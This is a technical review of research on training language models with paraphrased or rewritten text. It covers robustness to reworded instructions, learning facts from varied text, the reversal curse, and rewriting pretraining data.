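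Liu and colleagues used paraphrases to train all their later models, which cover 11 grading systems. The smallest of these models scored 95.9% on notes from the other generator and 89.8% on a harder set with clinical shorthand and findings from earlier visits. The harder set also contains more borderline cases, so the lower score is not due to wording alone.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

Paraphrase augmentation trains a model to give the correct answer to each wording separately. A consistency loss also penalises the model directly for answering two wordings differently. It usually uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

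Li and colleagues added such a penalty to their robot training. For each camera image, they ran the model with both the original instruction and a paraphrase, and added a multiple of the divergence between the two predictions to the usual loss. This model succeeded in 81.6% of attempts with paraphrases and 81.2% with held-out phrasings. The model trained with augmentation but no penalty had succeeded in 83.6% of attempts with each. None of the differences is statistically significant, and a weaker penalty made no measurable difference either.

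This is to be expected when every paraphrase comes with the right answer. If a model learns to predict the same movement from both wordings, its two predictions become similar even without a penalty for differences between them. A consistency loss should help more on unlabelled text, because it compares the model's predictions for two wordings and does not need the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues report small gains from a different version of the penalty, which compares the model's current prediction with a running average of its earlier predictions for the same case. Adding it to their smallest model raised accuracy on clinical decisions from 79.7% to 80.3%. Accuracy on diagnosis rose from 65.9% to 68.9%, a difference of five answers out of 164. Accuracy on grading also rose by 0.5 points, although the penalty did not apply to grading questions. A change of that size may be ordinary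 variation between training runs, and the gain on clinical decisions was only 0.6 points.

### Factual questions

Researchers have for years used paraphrases to make question-answering systems more robust. In 2019, Gan and Ng reworded questions from SQuAD, a dataset that tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a given passage. Some rewordings stayed close to the original question, while others used words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. Both kinds lowered the scores of several leading systems, and Gan and Ng proposed retraining the systems on automatically paraphrased questions.

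In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model has to answer from memory. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write difficult paraphrases. They rewarded the generator when a question-answering model got the original question right but the paraphrase wrong, as long as a judge model agreed that the two meant the same thing. They then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on such paraphrases of questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset, each paired with the original answer.

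To test the result, four generators each wrote eight paraphrases of every test question. The table gives scores on paraphrases from two of the generators, before and after fine-tuning. The questions come from SimpleQuestions and from PopQA, a collection not used in fine-tuning. The columns show the share of paraphrases answered correctly, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, and the share answered correctly in at least one.

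| Test questions | Generator | Paraphrases correct (%) | Correct in every wording (%) | Correct in at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

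Fine-tuning made the answers more consistent but did not increase the number of questions that the model could answer in at least one wording. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of those questions that the model answered correctly in every wording rose from 14% to 51%. Results were similar with the other two generators, so the model had not just adapted to the style of the generator that wrote its training data. These results do not show whether rewording can help a model learn new facts.

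However, Yu and colleagues report no control fine-tuned on the original questions, so it is unclear how much the paraphrases contributed. Fine-tuning on SimpleQuestions in any wording would teach a model what sort of short answer the dataset requires. It might also make the model more likely to give an answer at all. In one of the paper's examples, paraphrasing a question changed the model's answer from the correct one to "unknown". A model that had learned always to give an answer would avoid that error without understanding the question any better.

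The study also does not show that difficult paraphrases are better training material than ordinary ones, because it did not fine-tune a model on ordinary ones. The special generator had little advantage over a suitably prompted large model in finding errors. When TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly were paraphrased once, it got 46% wrong with the special generator's paraphrases and 51% wrong with DeepSeek-V3's. However, the special generator is much smaller and therefore cheaper to run.

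### Small and negative results

In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) compared ways to add examples of rare emotions to GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments. The five rarest emotions had between 75 (grief) and 291 (embarrassment) examples each. As a baseline, the researchers also tried copying the rare examples. They fine-tuned two small language models, LaBSE and DistilBERT, on each version of the data. The table gives the models' F1 scores on the five emotions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

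| Added examples | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Copies (3×) | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| Copies (5×) | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (six versions) | 0.256–0.388 | 0.213–0.307 |
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.377 | 0.387 |

For LaBSE, only one of the six sets of paraphrases did better than copying the original data. For DistilBERT, the best set only equalled five copies. All six sets beat the original data alone, so without the copying baseline they would all have looked successful.

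Back-translation with the translation service DeepL did best overall. It also stayed closest to the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.87, compared with about 0.69 for the paraphrases. Closeness may matter when the label is an emotion, since a fluent rewording can easily tone down embarrassment or grief. But translating through ten languages could also supply more versions of each comment.

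Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo produced text with an average similarity of only 0.15 to the originals, yet it raised the scores to 0.309 and 0.313, about as much as copying or good paraphrases did. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to preserving the meaning of the originals. Much of the benefit in this study probably came from giving the rare emotions more weight in training. The scores also vary widely between similar methods, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

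In *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the outputs instead of the inputs. Their model translates video of sign language into written sentences. They used GPT-4o to generate three paraphrases of each written sentence in the training data, trained the model on all four versions, and then finished training on the originals alone. The table gives BLEU-4 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a translation matches a reference in sequences of up to four words.

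| Dataset | Video clips | Distinct sentences | BLEU-4 without paraphrases | BLEU-4 with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German weather forecasts | 7,096 | 5,672 | 9.56 | 10.33 |
| Greek, recorded in a laboratory | 10,295 | 331 | 94.38 | 92.22 |
| Argentinian, from varied sources | 8,459 | 8,102 | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |

The Greek dataset repeats the same few sentences, so a model can score highly by memorising them. A model that has learned several ways to write each sentence will sometimes word a correct translation differently from the reference and lose points. Dal Bianco and colleagues also had a language model judge the meaning of the German and Greek translations, and report that BLEU understated the benefit of the paraphrases. The lower Greek score may therefore not mean worse translation, though it would still matter to anyone who needs fixed wording.

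In the Argentinian dataset, half of the vocabulary occurs only once. The paraphrases correctly kept these rare words but gave the model no new examples of the signs for them. The German gain is small, and some of it may be due to the additional stage of training that came with the paraphrases.

### Why the gains differ so much

The largest gains come from tests in which the wording changes. On reworded input, the robot trained on paraphrases gained 33 points and the clinical model gained 19. With the original wording, the robot did no better than the control, and the clinical model gained 0.3 points. The emotion and sign-language studies used ordinary test sets, as did most of the studies of varied paraphrases described earlier, so they could not have detected this benefit. They show only how well paraphrases substitute for more data. It seems that paraphrases sometimes help a little, and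 that copying the examples can do as well.

Training on paraphrases can also only restore performance that a model loses when its input is reworded. OpenVLA, which had learned a single string for each task, had 38 points to recover, while OpenVLA-OFT, which was less affected by new wording from the start, had 10. Reddit comments come from thousands of people and already vary widely, so a few paraphrases of each probably add less than they would to a list of ten commands.

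Finally, the model must already be able to do the task in the familiar wording. The clinical model graded 99.6% of standard notes correctly, and paraphrases extended that ability to other notes. Qwen3-8B could answer only about two-fifths of SimpleQuestions in any of the test wordings, so paraphrases had much less ability to extend. The Argentinian sign-language model could barely translate, and rewording its sentences made no difference.

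Even the best of these results relies on paraphrases written by language models. One of Anthropic's models wrote all of Li and colleagues' paraphrases, including the held-out ones, and another judged them. Li and colleagues collected no instructions from people, which they name as a limitation. Liu and colleagues used a second generator, and Yu and colleagues used four, all of them language models. People checked a sample of the *Hallucination-R1* paraphrases, but only for whether the meaning was preserved. The prompt for those paraphrases included suggestions such as double negatives and archaic language, which few users would choose.

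Automatic checks narrow the range of wordings further, since they tend to remove paraphrases that are vague or leave something out, and real requests are often both. Two sets of machine-written paraphrases for the same robot tasks show how much this matters. Li and colleagues told their generator to preserve every reference to an object, and the resulting paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points. Those in another benchmark, LIBERO-Para, lowered it by about 33 points, and LIBERO-Para attributes most of that drop to different words for the objects. A person who calls the ramekin "that little white dish" would be giving the robot this harder kind of test.

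## Learning facts from reworded text

Developers also use paraphrases to help a model learn new facts from text and recall them later. Suppose the shop trains a chatbot on its staff handbook, which contains the sentence "Returned boots go to the warehouse in Hull". A model that has memorised the sentence can complete "Returned boots go to the warehouse in" with "Hull". But if a customer asks "Where do I post my wellingtons back to?", the model has to recall the fact from a prompt that shares almost no words with that sentence.

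### 100,000 invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much these two abilities can differ. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program wrote each person's biography, with one sentence per fact, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." It chose each sentence's template from about 50.

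They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same kinds of question about the other half. The models had been trained on biographies of the people in the test but not on questions about them, so they could not have memorised the answers from earlier questions.

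With one biography per person, the model memorised the text. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, it predicted the next word or word fragment with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it correctly answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning data, but only 9.7% of the questions about everyone else. It did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, probably because the birth date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed.

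Varying the biographies raised the score, with the same model and training settings.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. A single biography with its sentences in random order gave only 4.4%, so the benefit came from presenting the same person's facts in several orders.

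Allen-Zhu and Li also got a high score without rewording anything. They mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, and the model scored 86.6% with only one biography per person. They compare this to a pupil who studies from past exam papers, because the model learned facts from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies. They recommend that developers reword important texts and add questions early, since fine-tuning on questions afterwards did not repair the damage.

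### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why variation helped, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal representation at different points in a biography. If a classifier can predict the employer from the representation right after the person's name, the model has connected the employer with the name.

For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time at earlier words and nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works for Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks those details. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifiers identified all six facts almost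 perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

This is a form of shortcut learning. In a text that never changes, the preceding sentences predict the employer as reliably as the name does, so nothing in the data favours the name. When the order varies, any other fact may come after the employer, but the name always comes first. An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li directly supports this explanation. They shuffled the facts in pairs, so that the birth date still always came before the birth city. How well a classifier could predict the city then depended heavily on whether the model had already read the date.

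A model can also learn to store facts this way from other people's biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and left the original group with one each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the added people. Its accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A company might therefore need to reword only some of its documents, if the rest are similar in form. In this experiment, though, half the people had varied biographies, and every biography covered the same six facts.

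A model that has stored a fact with a person's name cannot necessarily use it for every purpose. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that could give everyone's birth month correctly. With 25,000 training examples, the models still could not learn to say whether the month was even-numbered unless they wrote out the month first.

### Why another study found no lasting benefit

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, got a less favourable result. They took partly pretrained versions of OLMo and continued training them with added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Depending on the condition, the wording was either identical or newly paraphrased each time. Ordinary pretraining then continued.

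The researchers tested each fact with three kinds of incomplete sentence. One came word for word from the passage, another reworded it, and the third combined several of its facts. They measured how much training increased the log-probability of the correct ending, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it.

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases did, even on the reworded sentences. But the model also tended to forget what it had learned from them faster. If R is the share of the gain that remains, the change in R between steps t₁ and t₂ after its peak is approximately

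ΔR ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The constant a is larger when forgetting is faster. The table gives its value for a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

| Test sentence | After identical copies | After paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.25 | 0.21 |
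| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combining facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Paraphrasing slowed learning at first, but by step 2,000 the two kinds of training had produced similar gains.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Chang and colleagues asked the model to finish statements, and even their reworded statements stayed close to the passage, so the task was more like reciting than answering a question. Allen-Zhu and Li's model also finished sentences very well after training on one biography per person, and did poorly only when they asked it questions.

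Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose batch size as a different explanation in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. A batch is the set of texts that a training program processes before each adjustment to the model. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 texts, while Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 shorter ones.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-2 models on six documents, either repeating each document or alternating between it and nine paraphrases. The rest of each batch was general text. With a batch size of 64, the 7-billion-parameter model got better at drawing inferences from the repeated documents for about 20 exposures. It then overfitted, fitting the exact text so closely that it did much worse on the test. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures.

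At a batch size of 256, repetition worked nearly as well as paraphrasing for inferences. For stated facts, paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters when batches were small, but did worse than repetition at a batch size of 256 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Paraphrases slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger batches prevent overfitting because they contain more general text, so there is less overfitting for paraphrases to prevent.

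This fits the results of the two earlier studies, but the evidence comes from six documents, and the two earlier studies differ in more than batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li used no general text in their main experiments, so a larger batch would only have contained more biographies. If general text prevents overfitting, its share of the training data may matter more than batch size.

The experiment with added people suggests another possible explanation. Chang and colleagues started with a model already trained on billions of words about other subjects, many described in several ways. Paraphrases may have helped it less because it had learned to connect facts with names. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn to make that connection from the biographies. However, general text did not help those models, so pretraining may help only if it includes text similar in form to the new facts.

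### Paraphrases or other accounts of the same material

Lee and colleagues' main experiment compared paraphrases with auxiliary views. They collected 36 documents that OLMo-2 had not been trained on, 12 each of computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. Language models paraphrased each document and wrote auxiliary views of it as blog posts, textbook chapters, and questions with answers. For a paper on a training method, for instance, a paraphrase restates a step of a proof, while a question-and-answer page explains to a confused student why a term cancels.

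The researchers trained every model on the same number of tokens about the documents, repeating the originals and paraphrases more often to make up for the missing views. They asked multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and about conclusions that require combining facts. They also measured the log-probability of the correct phrase at the end of a factual statement, where closer to zero is better. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 1,024, with its original pretraining settings.

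| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences | Log-probability of factual phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 |
| Originals | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 |
| Originals, paraphrases and views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 |
| Views only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 |

Training on paraphrases made almost no difference compared with repeating the originals. The gap was 0.003, which chance could easily produce with 4,515 factual questions. The gap of 0.048 between paraphrases and views alone is much too large to be chance. The advantage of views alone on stated facts is surprising because the questions came from sentences in the original documents, which that model was never trained on.

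That model was better at picking the right answer from a list, but it did worse on the last measure because it was less likely to produce the document's own phrase. A law firm that needs the exact wording of a judgment would do better to train on the originals as well.

Neither extra text nor exposure to the answers explains why the views worked better. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that the views contained about 1.6 million tokens of distinct text, compared with about 2.2 million in the originals and nine paraphrases. Only 33% of the factual answer phrases appeared anywhere in the views, compared with 70% in the originals.

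The generator's own knowledge also seems to have mattered little. The researchers had 11 configurations of different language models write the views, and the trained model's best factual accuracy was between 0.385 and 0.405, compared with 0.377 for paraphrases. This accuracy did not correlate with how well the generator could answer the questions, but it did correlate with how much text the generator wrote (0.68), so some of the differences between generators may come from length.

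The generator in this comparison reworded one paragraph at a time and kept the section headings and technical terms. Its paraphrases therefore resemble Allen-Zhu and Li's reworded biographies with the facts in a fixed order, which gave 41%, compared with 96.6% when the facts were also reordered. A textbook chapter or an answer to a student has to reorganise the material as well as reword it. The experiment did not include reordered paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the views' advantage comes from new explanations and how much from a new order.

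Views barely helped the 1-billion-parameter model, and their benefit grew with model size. In a version of the experiment without the extra repetition, the 7-billion-parameter model's best scores on stated facts were 0.399 with views and 0.389 with paraphrases, a difference that could be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues added views to paraphrases for five other models, factual accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points. They got similar results with views written by people, but tried this for only two documents.

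Training on paraphrases changed the model's weights more than training on either repeated text or the mixture with views. The researchers suggest that some of this change encoded differences in wording, while the views let the model form a more general representation. The size of the change is only indirect evidence for this, because a large change could also reflect useful learning.

### Teaching one fact after another

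A company often needs to correct or add a single fact, such as a new warehouse address. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model a single fact, using invented ones such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on one fact at a time. Some training sets repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. Others contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with common knowledge.

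Some test questions required the model to use the fact. One asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the model to conclude that the vessel would melt, while lenient grading also accepted a correct statement of when Zorvathine melts. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model could state a fact but not use it. This difference was 26–28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and 3–4 points after varied training.

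Some of the varied examples went beyond paraphrasing and stated consequences of the fact, which gave the model practice at the kind of reasoning in the test. The researchers therefore ran a control with 24 different prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact. The difference between the scores was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 for repeated statements after the same number of training steps, so most of the benefit did not depend on examples that stated consequences. Extending the repeated training from 24 to 192 steps did not consistently improve results on the questions that required using the fact.

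They then taught the 4-billion-parameter model 20 facts in sequence and tested it on the first 19, using strict grading. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact was taught as a repeated statement and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. On a second set of facts, it scored 2.9% and 36.8%.

The researchers taught the model one original fact followed by ten others, and tested the effect of varied training separately for the original fact and the later ones. How well the model remembered the original fact depended on whether the training on the later facts was varied, not on whether the training on the original fact was. The table gives accuracy on the original fact at the end.

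| Training on the original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

After 20 rounds of repeated statements, the model could no longer use some of the facts it had learned, and 225 of its 327 wrong answers about them contained material from a fact it had learned later. Repetition may have taught the model to produce the latest statement whatever the question was about. The model still retained some information about the older facts, since it gave their original statements a much higher probability than it had before learning them.

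Repeated statements also changed the model's weights more than varied examples did over the same number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller changes from varied examples may explain part of the better retention. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on 20 facts. The experiment used a batch size of one and no general text, conditions under which Lee and colleagues' account predicts the most benefit from variation.

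### Varying the model's activations

Generating new paraphrases for every new fact takes time and money. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, describe a method called LaPael, which leaves the text alone and varies the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. In a few early layers of the network, LaPael replaces the list of numbers h that represents each token with

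h × ((1 − m) + m × z)

Here z is a list of random multipliers, one for each number in h, and m is a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise the token receives. If m is 0.5 and a multiplier is 1.4, the combined factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.2, so a 2.0 in h becomes 2.4. If m is 0, the token's numbers stay the same.

Small added networks choose m and the distribution of z for each token. To train them, the researchers give the model a sentence and several paraphrases of it, and record how its activations vary. They then adjust the added networks until noise on the original sentence produces activations with a similar average and spread. The training also pushes m towards 0 for names, because changing the representation of a name could change the fact. When the model learns new facts, each pass over a sentence uses different noise. The finished model runs without the added networks.

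Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sentences containing the answers to questions from three datasets. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which here measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Fine-tuning method | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 76.1 | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| Untrained random noise | 77.9 | 87.8 | 75.8 |
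| Original sentences and paraphrases | 80.5 | 92.3 | 81.2 |
| LaPael | 84.5 | 91.3 | 84.8 |

Training with LaPael worked better than training on paraphrases on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. Noise that was random rather than learned from paraphrases helped little or not at all, so the kind of variation mattered. Combining LaPael with paraphrases of the new sentences improved the results further.

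LaPael still needs paraphrases to train its noise, but only once and on other sentences. The version in the table used 1,000 sentences, and a version trained on 50 also worked well. Noise trained on one dataset also helped the model learn medical facts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model is still more accurate when it looks up documents as it answers than after either kind of fine-tuning.

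The sentences in this test were unusually easy to learn from, because the researchers had a language model write them from the test questions and answers. They say they did this partly because a document may state a fact in the opposite order from the question. On ordinary documents, LaPael raised the SQuAD score only from 29.7 to 34.7.

### Facts that the text states in only one order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to give A when prompted with B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set had 30 facts with the name first, and another had 30 with the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the original order. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters,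 on prompts it had not seen in training.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The paraphrases did not help the model reverse the facts. When given a description that had followed a person's name in training, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Language models can usually reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the model was not simply incapable of the inference.

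GPT-4 showed a similar difference with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when the researchers reversed those pairs and gave it the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence because they did not know what GPT-4 had been trained on. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current ones fail.

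The failure follows from training models to predict the next word. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington raises p(description | name), the probability of the description once the name has appeared. Answering "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" depends on p(name | description). Bayes' theorem relates the two probabilities, but next-word training does not make the model calculate one from the other. Thirty paraphrases with the name first give the model more practice at predicting the description, but none at predicting the name from the description.

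A sentence that begins with the film and ends with the director's name would also be a valid paraphrase, and it would give the model practice in producing the name from the film. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise report in their companion paper that models could not identify a person from a description unless the training text had put the description before the name. The developer has to ask the generator explicitly for reversed sentences, because thirty rewordings of a sentence can easily all keep the name at the front.

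Berglund and colleagues included some celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, but this did not teach the model to reverse facts about the others. By contrast, varied biographies of some people did help the model attach facts to other people's names.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automatically added a backward copy of every training example, such as "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". The model still reads from left to right, but in this copy it has to predict the name after the description. The researchers compare the backward text to a second language, from which the model can transfer knowledge to normal English.

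The program has to keep the words of a name in their usual order. If it reversed the order of all the words, the model would learn to produce "Barrington Daphne" and might not be able to turn this into the correct name. One version therefore detects names and keeps them intact. Another cuts the text at random into segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the segments, but keeps the word order within each one.

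The researchers tested both versions on invented celebrities with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the name had come first in training, ordinary fine-tuning gave 0% accuracy at recalling the name from the description. Keeping names intact raised this to 89.7%, and random segments raised it to 99.0%. When the description had come first, accuracy at recalling the description from the name was 4.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0% with random segments, and only 6.0% with names kept intact, because that version still broke up the descriptions.

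Golovneva and colleagues also reversed Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, so that each person's name came after all six facts. A model trained on random segments recalled the full name 99.8% of the time when given all six facts, but never when given only the birth date. Some people share a birth date, but a perfect model would still have been right about half the time. The model had connected each name with the six facts together rather than with each fact separately, much as the model trained on unvaried biographies had connected each employer with the sentences before it.

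## Rewriting pretraining documents instead of repeating them

Developers also rewrite text on the scale of whole pretraining collections, mainly because they are short of good text. Computing power has grown faster than the supply of well-written documents, and quality filters can reject up to 99% of what a web crawl collects, as Nguyen, Li and colleagues note in *Recycling the Web* (2025). A developer who has used all the documents that pass the filter can train on them again or have a language model rewrite them.

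### What repetition costs

A few repetitions do little harm. Researchers usually judge this by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that loss was lowest after three or four repetitions for Wikipedia and five or six for maths. Beyond that point, the model increasingly memorises. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports an extreme case with only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web pages. The loss of a 336-million-parameter model fell to 4.89 after about five passes, its lowest value, and had risen to 7.61 by the 32nd.

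Repeating a small part of the data can also harm the model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, June 2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% from a pool of documents that appeared R times each. The total amount of repeated text stayed the same, so a higher R meant a smaller pool.

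The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. The worst case was about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens for the largest model, and about 1,400 copies of a pool of 50,000 tokens for the smallest. Memorising a tiny pool probably takes up little of the model's capacity, and the model probably memorises little of a large pool that is repeated only a few times. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so it is not specific to language models.

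The worst value of R raised the loss by only 1.0–4.2%, but loss falls slowly as computing power increases. The researchers fitted this curve to runs without repetition, where C is the number of computing operations:

loss = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Cutting C to 67% multiplies the second term by 1.14. That term is about a fifth of the largest model's loss, so the total rises by less than 3%. When used to infer compute from loss, the curve implies that the worst repetition wasted a third of the largest model's compute and 19% of the smallest's. The fit uses six runs, and the researchers are more confident in the peak than in the exact percentages. They repeated exact copies, so the experiment does not show how much of this waste they would have avoided by rewriting the documents.

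### From WRAP to Kimi K2

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*, and later work has largely followed their method. They used the language model Mistral-7B to reword web pages in four styles: language simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when reworded. They trained new models on equal amounts of original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so that the models would also learn to read typing errors and untidy prose.

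A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 47.4% on eight general tests after training on 85 billion tokens of web text, and 49.4% when the researchers added rewrites of the same text. Doubling the web text instead gave 47.3%.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this method to train its large language model Kimi K2. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes three steps for rewriting factual text. The developers prompted the generator to use different styles and perspectives. They split long documents into short pieces, had the generator rewrite them in order with the earlier pieces as context, and joined the results. They also compared the meaning of each rewrite with its source. For maths, they rewrote documents as study notes and translated material from other languages into English.

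They tested the approach on an early version of K2, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model answers from memory.

| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten rewrites | 1 | 28.94 |

Ten rewrites beat ten repetitions of the original by 5.2 percentage points. Repeating a single rewrite ten times accounted for 3.6 of those points, and using ten different wordings added the other 1.6, a small difference for one run of each strategy. The developers do not specify whether they also kept the original alongside the single rewrite. If they did not, most of the gain came from something other than the number of wordings. In K2's actual training, they rewrote each collection at most twice.

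### Poor sources and larger models

Nguyen and colleagues rewrite documents that filters would normally reject. In their method, REWIRE, a 70-billion-parameter model works out what a web page is for and then writes a better version. They keep the best 10% of the rewrites and mix them with the best 10% of the original pages. About 82% of these rewrites came from pages outside that top 10%. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture raised its average score on 22 tests from 42.0 to 44.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Starting from twice as many web pages, without rewrites, gave 42.5.

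In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) studied Portuguese text and found much less benefit from rewriting poor sources. They took 10 billion tokens of pages that scored high for educational or scientific content and 10 billion tokens of pages that scored low. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote both sets in WRAP's four styles. The researchers then trained two mainly English models further, either on the originals and rewrites or on the originals repeated. The table gives each model's best average on 44 Portuguese tests, where guessing again scores 0.

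| Training text | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages and rewrites | 41.0 | 15.1 |
| Good pages repeated | 38.5 | 13.7 |
| Poor pages and rewrites | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Poor pages repeated | 35.2 | 15.1 |

Almeida and colleagues report that rewriting good pages raised the larger model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor pages raised it by 0.5. The 3.4-point gain compares scores at the end of training, when the score of the model trained on repeated pages had already fallen from its peak. Comparing each model's best score gives a gain of 2.5 points, so part of the reported benefit came from avoiding the decline that repetition causes. On general knowledge, the larger model did better without the rewrites (48.2 against 44.8), perhaps because some of them distorted facts. The rewritten sets also contained about four times as much distinct text, although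 this was true for both good and poor pages.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found the same pattern in English with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Replacing half of a set of good pages with tutorials based on them raised the average on 12 tests from 11.8 to 14.3. For poor pages, the same change raised it from 8.8 to 9.6. But mixing rewrites of poor pages with good originals gave 13.0, compared with 11.8 for good pages alone. The quality of the originals in the mix probably explains much of the disagreement, because Nguyen and colleagues also used good originals, whereas the Portuguese study mixed rewrites of poor pages with the poor pages themselves.

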